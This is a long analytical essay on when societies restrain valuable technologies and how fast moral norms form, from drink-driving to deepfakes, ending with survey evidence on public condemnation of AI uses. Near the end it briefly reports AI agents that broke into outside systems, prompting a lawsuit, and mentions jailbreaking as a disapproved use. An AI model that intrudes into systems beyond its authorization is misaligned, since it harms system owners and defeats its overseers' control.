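*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, compares three possible cases of restraint that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment, come closest to restraint by conscience. AI Impacts estimates that they might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Medical researchers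 already had a duty not to harm volunteers, and review boards enforced it. But it is unclear whether the drug companies gave up much money by not running the trials, since demand for vaccines would have been similar a month or two later.

Scientists and campaigners held back even small experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, and the cost at a thousandth of that. The taboo on research depended heavily on a few prestigious people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

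Outdoor geoengineering experiments remained difficult. In an essay on protest movements, Charlie Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of cancelling one prominent experiment, SCOPEx, by 30 to 60 percentage points. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and had taken part in protests against AI, so the range is little more than an informed guess. The lack of deployment is weaker evidence of moral restraint than the lack of research, because nobody has yet had an urgent need to cool the planet.

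Law and cost explain most of the restraint in nuclear power. Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Public fear helped produce those rules, so moral feeling did matter, but a company in 1985 could decide against building a reactor without having any moral objection to it.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered, and that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. Maas thinks people underestimate such restraint because they remember the weapons that exist and forget the ones nobody built. But he attributes many cases to cost, politics or rivalry between institutions, and only a few to genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

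The cases help explain when ethical restraint lasts. Agreement is easier among a small number of actors, but that did not stop the Soviet biological programme, which others could not see. A nuclear explosion, by contrast, is impossible to hide. Existing duties also help, since doctors needed no new principle to object to challenge trials or to He Jiankui's gene editing. Low gain from breaking the restraint may matter most. Gas was of limited use against soldiers with masks, and armies went back to it against people without them. Similarly, Asilomar came before there was a biotechnology industry to object.

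Maas finds that several features that aided past restraint are weak or missing in AI. Technologies that people gave up often needed long development with no profitable product along the way, belonged to a single institution, or already repelled the public. AI laboratories can hold back a model for a time, as they do in staged releases, but they earn money from each generation of models while they build the next.

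## How long the cases took, and what can be forecast from them

Biologists had a working rule for recombinant DNA about three years after their first public warning, while British drivers took decades to become ashamed of drink-driving. The table compares these cases with the others, using the five dates needed to calculate each lag. A dash means the date is unknown.

| Case | Common use | Harm shown | First law or rule | Majority objects | Near-consensus with shame | Lag in years | Main drivers |
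|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving, Britain | – | 1959 | by 1897 (alcohol limit 1967) | by 1986 | by 2014 | 27 to 55 | Police tests, advertising |
| Smoking near others indoors | – | 1986 | – (first ban in bars, late 1990s) | – | 2006 to 2022, if at all | 20 to 36, if complete | Evidence of harm to bystanders, bans |
| Phone use at the wheel, US | – | 1997 | 2001 | by 2025 | not yet | 28 or more (censored) | Crash research, laws |
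| File sharing | 1999 | disputed | older copyright law | not in the US by 2017 | not yet | 27 or more (censored) | Lawsuits, then cheap streaming |
| Sexual deepfakes | – | 2017 | 2019 | by 2025 in the UK | not yet | 8 or more (censored) | Likeness to stolen nudes |
| Nuclear attack on a city, US public | – | 1945 | – | not by 2017 | not yet | about 70 or more (censored) | – |
| Nuclear first use, US officials | – | 1945 | – | – | by 1991 | up to 46 | World opinion, fear of precedent |
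| Poison gas, governments | 1915 | 1915 | 1899 | – | not shown | 10 to a treaty | Fear of retaliation, treaties |
| Recombinant DNA, biologists | early 1970s | feared from 1973 | 1976 | – | not measured | 3 to a working rule | Colleagues, research grants |
| Heritable gene editing, geneticists | after 2012 | feared from 2015 | – | by 2018 | not measured | 3 to open condemnation | Colleagues, summits |
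| Jaywalking, US cities | about 1910 | – | 1925 | about 1930 | not measured | about 20 to acceptance | Car industry, ridicule |

The lags for biologists, geneticists and governments end at an earlier stage than the public's, with a rule, a treaty or a wave of condemnation, because nobody surveyed geneticists or generals about guilt. So the table does not show that biologists internalized a norm eighteen times as fast as drivers. American officials are the only elite group with a date for the last stage, and if Tannenwald read their records correctly, they may have taken almost as long as British drivers to reach it.

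The norm against indoor smoking is hard to date because pollsters asked people whether they supported bans, not whether they would feel guilty about smoking near others. In 2006 Scottish smokers were on average neutral about a ban in pubs, so the norm was probably incomplete then. If it was complete by 2022, when the long American survey series ended, the lag was 20 to 36 years.

### Drink-driving from each starting point

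The 2014 survey shows that British drivers had internalized the norm by then. Earlier evidence comes from Riley's *Drink-driving*, which drew on interviews with 1,700 drivers in 1986. According to an extract from what appears to be the same report, in a collection at IDS Mannheim, a German language institute, more than four in five drivers in each main group thought it morally unacceptable to drive over the limit, and almost all expected their families to disapprove. Yet more than a third found it hard to have a social life without some drinking and driving, and almost half the younger men thought they were likely to drive over the limit in the next year. Disapproval was therefore nearly universal by 1986, but many drivers still expected to break the norm.

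Internalization therefore probably happened between 1986 and 2014. A written answer in Hansard (1997) suggests it happened well within that period. Over the previous twenty years, the share of male drinkers who said they left the car at home had risen from 54% to 75%, and the share who arranged for someone else to drive from 48% to 61%.

| Starting point | Years to 1986 | Years to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
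| 1897: first drink-driving charge | 89 | 117 |
| 1932: tighter law | 54 | 82 |
| 1959: study shows the effect of small doses | 27 | 55 |
| 1967: legal limit | 19 | 47 |
| 1976: regular government campaigns begin | 10 | 38 |
| 1979: accurate records begin | 7 | 35 |

The 1976 date, three years before the campaign history by Bullmore and Watkins begins, comes from a minister's statement in Hansard (1987). The same change took from 7 to 117 years, depending on the start and end dates used. Counted from 1959, when the study of small doses came out, the lag is 27 to 55 years.

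### A median that counts unfinished cases

Medical researchers also have to deal with censored cases, since some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which keeps each unfinished case in the calculation until its record stops. Each time a norm becomes internalized, the estimate changes as follows:

new share unfinished = old share unfinished × (cases still followed − 1) ÷ cases still followed

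Six of the cases in the table concern what the general public thinks about a misuse of technology. Taking the latest plausible dates for the two finished norms, the calculation runs like this:

| Years since harm shown | What happens | Cases still followed | Share of norms unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Record on sexual deepfakes stops | 6 | 100% |
| 27 | Record on file sharing stops | 5 | 100% |
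| 28 | Record on phones at the wheel stops | 4 | 100% |
| 36 | Norm on indoor smoking complete | 3 | 100% × 2/3 = 67% |
| 55 | Norm on drink-driving complete | 2 | 67% × 1/2 = 33% |
| About 70 | Record on nuclear attack stops | 1 | 33% |

The median is 55 years, the point at which the share of unfinished cases first falls to half or less. Averaging only the two finished cases would have given about 45. The median is higher because it includes the nuclear case, which was still unfinished after the other two had ended.

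Other reasonable choices of cases and dates give different medians. One could leave out the nuclear case, because ordinary people cannot drop a nuclear bomb. The share of cases still unfinished then falls to exactly half at 36 years and stays there until 55, so the median lies somewhere between 36 and 55 years. If one also uses the earliest dates for smoking and drink-driving, the share reaches half at 27 years.

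Using the earliest dates has the opposite effect if the nuclear case is included. The smoking norm then takes 20 years to become widely internalized and the drink-driving norm takes 27, while the norms on file sharing, phones and nuclear attack are still not widely internalized after longer periods. The share of norms not yet widely internalized never drops below 60%, so the median time lies beyond the end of the record.

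The six cases have a median duration of about 55 years, with a range from 27 to more than 70. Only two of them are finished, and indoor smoking counts as finished only on a generous reading. Adding one more well-documented norm could shift the median by decades.

### Biases in the choice of cases

Historians write about drink-driving because the campaign against it worked. Failed campaigns leave little record, unless they fail as spectacularly as the campaign against alcohol did. Any list of well-known norms therefore includes too many successes, and the true median time to internalization is probably longer than the estimate.

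The cases also come mostly from Britain and the United States. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) reports a survey in which 98% of Norwegians thought it morally wrong to drive after four or more drinks, compared with 78% of Australians and 71% of Americans. Three-quarters of Norwegians said almost all groups choose a sober driver, but only 16% of Americans did. Norway had a legal limit decades before Britain, so Norwegians may have begun to change their views earlier. They may also have changed faster, in which case a median drawn from English-speaking countries would be too long for Norway.

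Surveys tend to begin after a government has started to worry about a problem. British researchers began detailed tracking of drink-driving in 1979, twelve years after the legal limit was introduced. Kelvey, who patrolled the roads before Christmas in the early breathalyser years, told The Independent's *Drink-driving 2014 Christmas campaign* (2014) that he did not remember "seeing any shame involved" and that drivers thought they had been unlucky. In a useful poll from 1977, before the tracking surveys, 31% of motorists wanted a stricter limit, compared with 44% in 1986, according to *Drinking and driving Great Britain data note 7*.

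When surveys begin late, a lag can look too long if the norm was already in place by the first survey, or too short if historians measure the lag from that survey.

### Objections that faded

All the public cases in the median calculation began with an objection that at least some people still hold. But objections to a technology can disappear, and a forecaster who ignores the ones that have disappeared will expect too many new norms.

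In vitro fertilization, in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body, produced its first baby, Louise Brown, in England in 1978. The method caused much controversy on ideological and health grounds, according to Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*. Some critics demanded a ban on the research. Yet *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that 77% of Australians already supported the treatment for infertile married couples in 1981, and 86% did in 2001. In 2024, 82% of Americans called it morally acceptable and 10% called it wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*.

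These figures show wide acceptance of IVF within three years of the first birth, at least in Australia, but not that a majority had ever opposed it. Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy birthday Louise* argues that people are rewriting the history and that the first reaction was wonder and hope. The centre is a campaign group with a stake in this argument, since a story of groundless early fears helps its opponents, who want to move on to cloning and designer babies. The Australian figures support its reading, but they begin after the first birth, when people had already seen a healthy child. Attitudes may well have been harsher while the method was still experimental. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* gives the more usual account, in which intense debate gave way to acceptance as the treatment became common.

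Most people seem to have dropped the general worry about unnatural births, but many still object to destroying frozen embryos, which they regard as killing someone. Americans divided 49% to 43% on whether destroying them is moral.

Alarm over new media has faded more completely. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a study of why people think new things corrupt the young, notes that critics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries thought novels wasted young minds. In the early twentieth century, critics complained that radio was replacing reading. As the study's title suggests, people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young once they have experience with it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes similar "privacy panic cycles" over inventions from the portable camera to the drone.

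Some objectors also had a financial interest in objecting. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who complained in the 1470s that cheap printing let young girls read Ovid. His monastery earned much of its income from copying books by hand. A reader replied that some alarms are justified and that critics of social media were essentially right. Nobody can know in advance which alarms will last, so a forecast has to allow for the alarm either lasting or fading.

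The estimate changes a great deal if the faded objections to in vitro fertilization, novels and radio are added to the six public cases as norms that will never be internalized. Six cases instead of three are then unfinished going into year 36, and five instead of two going into year 55. The unfinished share falls to 83% and then to 67%, so only a third of the norms are internalized after 55 years and there is no median. The choice of these three additions is arbitrary. Adding the scares over pinball machines, comic books and "video nasties" (violent films on videotape) that *Social media and moral panics* lists would lower the internalized share further. The median of 55 years applies only to objections that last, and history alone doesn't show how to recognize those early.

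### Forecasting from arguments

Moral argument theory forecasts how an opinion will change from the reasons people give for it, so it needs no past data on the issue. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) sort moral arguments into six kinds. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty concern individuals, and nearly everyone finds them relevant. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity concern the group and its traditions, and persuade mainly moral conservatives.

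An opinion has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite view. People usually defend gay marriage on grounds of fairness and liberty and oppose it on grounds of purity and authority, so acceptance has the advantage.

The model divides a population into liberals and conservatives. At each step, a person has a small chance *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. A conservative who hears an argument for the opposite view switches with probability *s*, whichever view it is. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with the same probability, but away from it only with probability (1 − *a*) × *s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage, between 0 and 1. If *L*, *C* and *M* are the shares of liberals, conservatives and everyone who hold the advantaged opinion, then at each step:

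change in L = d × s × [(1 − L) × M − (1 − a) × L × (1 − M)]

change in C = d × s × (M − C)

If half of each group holds the opinion and *a* is 0.4, the bracket for liberals is 0.25 − 0.15, or 0.10, so the opinion spreads among liberals while conservatives do not change. The liberals who switched raise the overall share *M* slightly above *C*, and conservatives begin to follow at the next step. If *a* were 0.8, the opinion would at first spread twice as fast among liberals. Opinion also changes faster where there are more liberals.

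To measure the advantage, researchers ask people for their own view, then ask which arguments on a list could support it and which could support the opposite view. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) found in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* that men and women, young and old, and liberals and conservatives largely agree on which arguments support which views. The measure therefore depends little on who answers, so a small survey is enough.

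An experiment with 375 people supports the main assumption. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, showed people short arguments on nine issues, such as pornography and police violence, and measured their opinions before and after. Arguments about harm and fairness could change the opinions of both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity changed those of conservatives. The experiment measured only the immediate effect of a few sentences.

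The model also assumes that people change their minds, which Kiley and Vaisey found to be rare. But the clearest exception in their data was gay rights, where the argument advantage is unusually large.

### How the forecasts fared

The first test of the theory used 44 years of American polling. Jansson and Strimling report that the net support an opinion had from arguments about individuals explained more than half of the variation in how fast views changed on 74 issues. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and trends in support for 35 policies. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says that same-sex marriage gained support quickly, while opinion on euthanasia and banning pornography changed slowly because both sides have strong arguments.

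Explaining past trends is easier than forecasting new ones. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published forecasts for 102 opinions before the next round of the General Social Survey came out. They worked in log odds, the natural logarithm of the share of people who hold an opinion divided by the share who don't:

future log odds = present log odds + time × (α + β × argument advantage)

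The researchers estimated from past trends that α was 0.00 and β was 0.24, so an opinion with no advantage should stay where it is. Using the same method and data up to 2010, they predicted opinion in 2018 with a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change and 5.3 for extending each opinion's past trend. They measured the arguments after 2010, so this was not a pure forecast.

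The researchers planned the real test of their forecasts for 2020, but covid delayed the survey until the following winter and moved it from face-to-face interviews to the internet. The response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The new survey included 60 of the 102 opinions, and the researchers adjusted their forecasts for the later date.

| Forecast for 2021 | Typical error, all 60 opinions | Typical error, 46 opinions | Right direction, all 60 |
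|---|---|---|---|
| From arguments | 5.4 points | 4.0 points | 68% |
| From past trends | 5.4 points | 4.3 points | 60% |
| No change | 5.7 points | 4.6 points | – |

The researchers had decided in advance to test whether the argument-based forecast would beat the assumption of no change. It did, but only by about a third of a percentage point. It did worst on free speech for people who want a military government, where it was less accurate than assuming no change. The survey took place after the protests over George Floyd's murder and around the time of the attack on the US Capitol, and the table leaves out 14 opinions connected to these events. The argument-based forecast got the direction right for 76% of the remaining 46. The researchers chose what to exclude after seeing the results, so the better figures that followed are weaker evidence.

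For the 2025 study, a broader test, Strimling and colleagues used surveys from 94 societies, some going back to the 1980s, to estimate how fast opinion had changed on 33 issues. They measured the argument advantage of each opinion with 965 people in the United States and Greece, and the answers from the two countries were almost identical. The correlation between advantage and speed of change was 0.87 for ten issues in 50 societies, 0.54 for fifteen issues in 14 societies, and 0.63 for all 33 issues. Across all 33, argument advantage therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in how fast opinion changed. Opinion also moved faster in societies where people relied more on arguments about individuals.

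The theory was clearly wrong about immigrants' rights. Arguments about fairness strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. The researchers suggest that migration had increased and people worried about its effects, which the model doesn't include. Another wrong prediction is less prominent but matters more for norms against harm. The arguments were against parents beating their children, yet in the 35 countries with data people became slightly more likely to call it justifiable. The surveys also have limited coverage of the Global South.

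### Two technology wrongs

None of the 33 issues concerns a technology, and nobody seems to have measured the argument advantage for sexual deepfakes or file sharing. But the likely arguments are easy enough to list, and the measured speeds at which other opinions changed give a rough timetable.

People can condemn sexual deepfakes for humiliating the victim and violating her rights. The best reply appeals to liberty, and it is much stronger for a fake kept private than for a published one. According to the theory, condemning publication therefore has a large advantage and condemning private use a smaller one, so opinion should harden faster against publishing deepfakes than against making them for private use. Pollsters could check this by asking about each separately.

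Among the 33 issues, the view that homosexuality is justifiable spread fastest, gaining 0.65 in log odds per decade on average. In the 2025 British survey, about 25% of people saw nothing wrong with sexual deepfakes or were neutral about them, leaving about 75% who did neither. At 0.65 per decade, that 75% share would reach 90% in about 17 years, around 2042, which is 25 years after the first videos. At 0.25 per decade, roughly the speed for abortion and prostitution, it would take about 44 years. Both estimates are for condemnation, and shame may take longer. But the theory's surveys leave out neutral answers, and doing the same here would raise the starting share and shorten the wait.

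Attitudes toward file sharing should change more slowly because both sides have arguments about harm and fairness. Copying may be unfair to musicians, but sharing with a friend is generous, and the owner still has the original. The argument that copying is illegal appeals to authority, which, according to the theory, should persuade only some people.

The polling record fits this. Among American adults with an opinion, the share who called unauthorized copying stealing was 47% in 2000 and 57% in 2017, an apparent increase of about 0.24 in log odds per decade. At that rate, it would not reach 90% until near the end of the century. The two surveys asked about different kinds of copying, so it is uncertain whether the share rose or fell.

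Deliberate pressure can move opinion faster than arguments do by themselves. Between 1992 and 1996, while the government was advertising heavily and the police were testing more drivers, the share of British men who said it was wrong to drive after a couple of drinks rose from 69% to 78%, or about 1.2 in log odds per decade. That is almost twice as fast as the fastest of the 33 issues, though the speeds for those issues are averages across many countries, and single countries can move faster. The theory also applies only to issues people talk about, and Strimling told Nautilus that effective arguments are not enough otherwise.

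The theory forecasts what people will say is wrong, not what they will do. It is therefore of little use for texting while driving, because nearly all American drivers already expect others to condemn it.

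## What the public already judges wrong about AI

Public opinion on AI is only a few years old, and pollsters have mostly measured worry. People can worry about AI, want rules for it and condemn some uses of it all at once, but only condemnation can turn into an internalized norm. Someone who worries about AI may still use it every day, and someone who wants the government to control it may feel no guilt about anything they do with it.

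### Worry and support for rules

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation.

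Democrats and Republicans differed more in how much they worried about AI than in how much they supported rules for it. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In a YouGov poll taken a week earlier, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control a priority.

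None of these questions is about whether any use of AI is wrong. In Yanovitzky's study of drunk driving, concern rose much faster than disapproval. Concern about AI could likewise stay high for years without making anyone ashamed of using it.

So far, AI use is growing. A 2026 Pew poll, reported by Landymore in the magazine Futurism, found that 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in about a year.

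### A moral reaction within two years

The most direct evidence of condemnation comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht, Yoel Inbar and colleagues. The researchers analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found levels of moral language about AI comparable to those for genetically modified food and vaccines. Inzlicht's summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, puts AI above both. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

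These headlines were all American, and they record editors' word choices, which may not match what readers think. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) sorted the moral language of news stories into words of caution, such as "risk" and "privacy", and words of innovation, such as "growth" and "creativity". It describes North American coverage as biased towards caution by world standards. In the Netherlands, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* tracked news coverage of ChatGPT and surveyed the public repeatedly. Dutch people heard about ChatGPT quickly, but the study found no clear sign of a moral panic, and reading the news did not change people's views of ChatGPT's effects on society.

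Surveys are better evidence of condemnation. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would object whatever the consequences, that a little was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere, answers that psychologists treat as signs of moral conviction. An earlier version of their paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but most opponents of chatbots did not.

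These absolute opponents are a minority. If they make up more than half of the 44% who opposed the least popular use, they are between 22% and 44% of the public. For the most popular use, the same reasoning gives 3% to 6%. In Scott, Inbar and Rozin's survey on genetically modified food, absolute opponents made up about 45% of respondents. So AI probably has fewer firm opponents among the public than modified food did, although it attracted as much moral language in the news.

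Gray and Schein objected that the answers about modified food were only hypothetical, and the same objection applies to AI. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues partly answer it because they also measured behaviour. They invited earlier participants back, 75 and 573 days after the surveys, to do a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on the surveys' moralization scale (roughly the distance between an average person and someone stricter than five in six others) used AI 42% less.

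This is a correlation, so other differences between people could explain it. Someone who condemns AI may also think it does poor work, or may have less practice with it. Still, the survey answers predicted a choice that people made more than a year and a half later and that required them to give something up. Nobody has shown the same for the people who came to moralize meat-eating in the studies by Feinberg and colleagues.

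Within about 20 months of ChatGPT's launch, some Americans held moral objections to AI that were firm enough to predict behaviour. Inzlicht described the 573-day result in March 2026, so the survey that preceded it took place by August 2024 at the latest. That is very fast compared with drink-driving, but a committed minority shows only that a norm is emerging. Some objectors may also have distrusted such machines long before ChatGPT.

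People's objections also tended to extend across different uses of AI. The researchers tested whether people had a separate attitude to each use or one attitude that shaped all their answers, and the single attitude fitted the data best. Someone who objected to AI art, for example, was also likely to object to legal AI. People who moralized AI usually defended their position in practical terms, and the researchers suspect that the moral reaction came first and the reasons later. The statistical model cannot establish this order, and people who condemn something because they think it does harm would also talk about harm.

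Objecting to AI as such does little to help people identify misuse. In its purest form, the objection applies both to a student who asks a chatbot to explain algebra and to a fraudster who clones someone's voice, and it has little influence on the half of American adults who use chatbots. None of the four uses named above is a misuse in the way drunk driving is. The quick moral reaction to AI is therefore weak evidence of how soon people will come to feel that particular abuses are wrong.

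### Which uses people find unacceptable

People do distinguish between uses of AI when researchers ask about enough of them. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate 12 out of 100 ways of using or treating AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Participants also marked whether each one was risky, dishonest or unnatural, whether it benefited someone, and whether it reduced accountability.

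Average ratings ran from 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant to 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Five qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) together predicted 91.4% of the variation in these averages, with each item's rating predicted from the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted only 69.6%, so people also seem to care about the other three for their own sake.

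The researchers fitted a separate formula to the 20 items about how people treat AI systems:

rating = 6.44 − 2.01 × risky + 0.26 × beneficial − 2.73 × dishonest − 2.74 × unnatural − 0.81 × reduces accountability

In the formula, the value for each quality is the share of people who ticked it. One item described a company that deliberately trains an AI on false data to bias its results. Of those who judged it, 57% called it risky, 45% beneficial to someone, 95% dishonest and 34% unnatural, and 40% said it reduced accountability. The formula predicts an average rating of 1.56, and the actual average was 1.50. Dishonesty lowers the rating by 2.6 points, more than any other quality.

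These predictions are partly circular, since someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To reduce this bias, the researchers gave equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, still a lot for five yes-or-no questions.

Two of the low-rated items resemble acts that AI companies treat as misuse. Forcing a personal AI to do things its makers programmed it to refuse, usually called jailbreaking, averaged 2.64. An organization forcing an AI beyond its safety limits averaged 1.61, though the description mentioned possible damage to the system, which some people may have objected to. Sympathy for the AI probably doesn't explain these ratings, since people on average found it acceptable to shut down a system that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24).

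These results are compatible with a single general attitude that varies from person to person, because Eriksson and colleagues mainly studied differences between uses of AI, which accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. For example, a strict person and a lenient one can both think an AI should not launch missiles but disagree about nearly everything else.

Familiarity may weaken the general objection to AI. Participants with more experience of AI accepted more uses of it, although the correlation was modest (0.22). The public also tended to accept the uses it knew best, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.73. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that use leads to acceptance, which leads to more use. A single survey cannot confirm this, because people may simply try uses they already accept. If they are right, opposition to AI itself may fade as the general worry about in vitro fertilization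 did. Objections to particular misuses might weaken too, since people generally saw less dishonesty in the uses they had experienced.

### Speeches, songs and news

Dishonesty may also explain why people dislike learning that AI was involved in something they enjoyed or trusted. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults to imagine seven such discoveries (*From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*).

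| What people learn about AI | Would react more negatively | No change |
|---|---|---|
| It helped write a candidate's speech they liked | 71% | 25% |
| It will decide whether they get a loan | 57% | 35% |
| It wrote a news article that informed them | 56% | 36% |
| It made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| It recommended a doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% |
| It was the customer service agent they spoke to | 41% | 53% |
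| It made a song they liked | 38% | 58% |

In every case people learn only afterwards that AI was used, so their answers combine dislike of AI with dislike of being misled. Secrecy probably does not explain the reaction to speeches, because politicians have long used human speechwriters without announcing it. Some voters may accept a speechwriter but feel that a candidate who uses AI has not bothered to think. The speech question is also the only one about a person. Respondents said they would like the candidate less, which is closer to moral disapproval than liking a painting less would be.

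Younger people were much stricter than older people about AI art, though they were more lenient about file sharing and drink-driving. Among adults under 30, 66% would like a painting less if they learned AI had made it, and 53% would like a song less, compared with 36% and 26% of those aged 65 and over. If these views last as people age, generational replacement will slowly strengthen a norm against passing off AI art as human work. With 66% of new adults and 36% of those who die holding the view about paintings, the replacement formula gives a rise of half a percentage point a year, from 49% to 59% over 20 years.

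This was a single survey, so nobody can yet say how fast a norm on disclosure is forming. Many respondents were probably considering these situations for the first time, because awareness of AI was still growing. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 47% of adults had heard a lot about AI in June 2025, up from 26% in December 2022.

### Machines that kill without a human decision

People also have a general attitude to military AI and a firm objection to one use of it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses, from analysing satellite images to finding and destroying enemy units with no human intervention. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as machines took over more of the decision. The fully autonomous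 defence system had the least support in every country.

The researchers also measured principled opposition by asking whether people agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who agreed were more likely to reject the fully autonomous weapon, but their principles did little to predict their views of military AI overall. The best predictor of support for military AI was whether people thought AI in general would benefit society, followed by how willing they were to see their country use force. This resembles the single attitude that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found. But the main analysis averaged all six uses of military AI, and the principle applies directly to only one, so the method was likely to make principled opposition look unimportant.

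People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. This is another reason not to read worry about AI as disapproval of using it.

A norm about who may decide to kill can be stronger than a norm against the killing itself. About half of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's experiment preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to an invasion, but in Eriksson and colleagues' study, letting an AI make decisions about nuclear launches was the least acceptable of the 100 items tested. Those respondents may also have thought an AI was more likely to launch by mistake, since 94% called the idea risky.

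In a January 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues, publics were fairly tolerant of AI uses in which a human still makes the final decision. Soon afterwards the United States bombed Iran, reportedly using AI to help select targets, and reports of civilian deaths followed. Repeating the survey could show whether identifiable victims turn people against such uses.

### Clear thinking or a check on power

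In Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), the announcement of a talk, Inzlicht argues that moralizing AI is a mistake because it makes people ignore evidence, give up benefits and treat a factual question as settled. The grading task offers some support, since people who condemned AI turned down help that would have benefited them. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, which introduces Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), he writes that attitudes to AI have moved from preferences to good versus evil. This overstates the public's view, since most people don't oppose AI, and he has since stressed that the moralizers are a minority.

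Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) is more cautious about whether flat moral rejection of AI is a mistake. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, she accepts that such rejection could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and moralization.

The main reply to Inzlicht is that moral feeling is one of the few ways weak groups can restrain strong ones. AI companies have money, lobbyists and most of the information about their own products. Someone who promises to change their mind whenever the evidence changes depends on whoever supplies it. For decades, smokers who waited for proof were waiting partly on companies that hid what they knew about nicotine. Mothers Against Drunk Driving had little new evidence about alcohol, but its members' anger helped produce hundreds of laws.

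History also shows the limits of this reply. Many of the people who signed Cincinnati's petition to limit the speed of cars were presumably angry about deaths, but they lost to the car dealers. People can also be morally certain that something harmless is wrong, as they were about novels and radio. The reply is strongest where a company controls the evidence and weakest where outsiders can test a product themselves, as they can with much of what chatbots do.

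Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, share many of the complaints of anti-AI protesters but think the protesters have the wrong target. "AI" can mean a statistical method, a chatbot, a data centre or an imagined future machine, and protest posters show both killer robots and figures on chatbots' water use. They argue that condemning all of this as one thing makes AI look like an independent agent and draws attention away from the people and companies who make decisions about it. They add that companies benefit from the alarm, because a warning that a product could destroy civilization also advertises its power.

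The first part of this argument fits the survey evidence, since Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people hold a single attitude to all AI. The second part is more doubtful. Alarm may help companies raise money, but eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, which could cost companies a good deal. The danger from autonomous systems is also not just hype, since California is suing OpenAI over agents that broke into outside systems.

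A narrower norm against particular misuses of AI might satisfy both sides. Someone who objects to politicians passing off AI speeches as their own, or to weapons that choose their own targets, can say who does wrong and who suffers, and evidence can count for or against the claim. The campaign against drinking failed, but most drinkers later came to condemn drunk driving. People who use AI every day could likewise come to condemn particular misuses, but they are unlikely to adopt a norm that condemns their own everyday use.

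## Informal norms on AI developers and deployers

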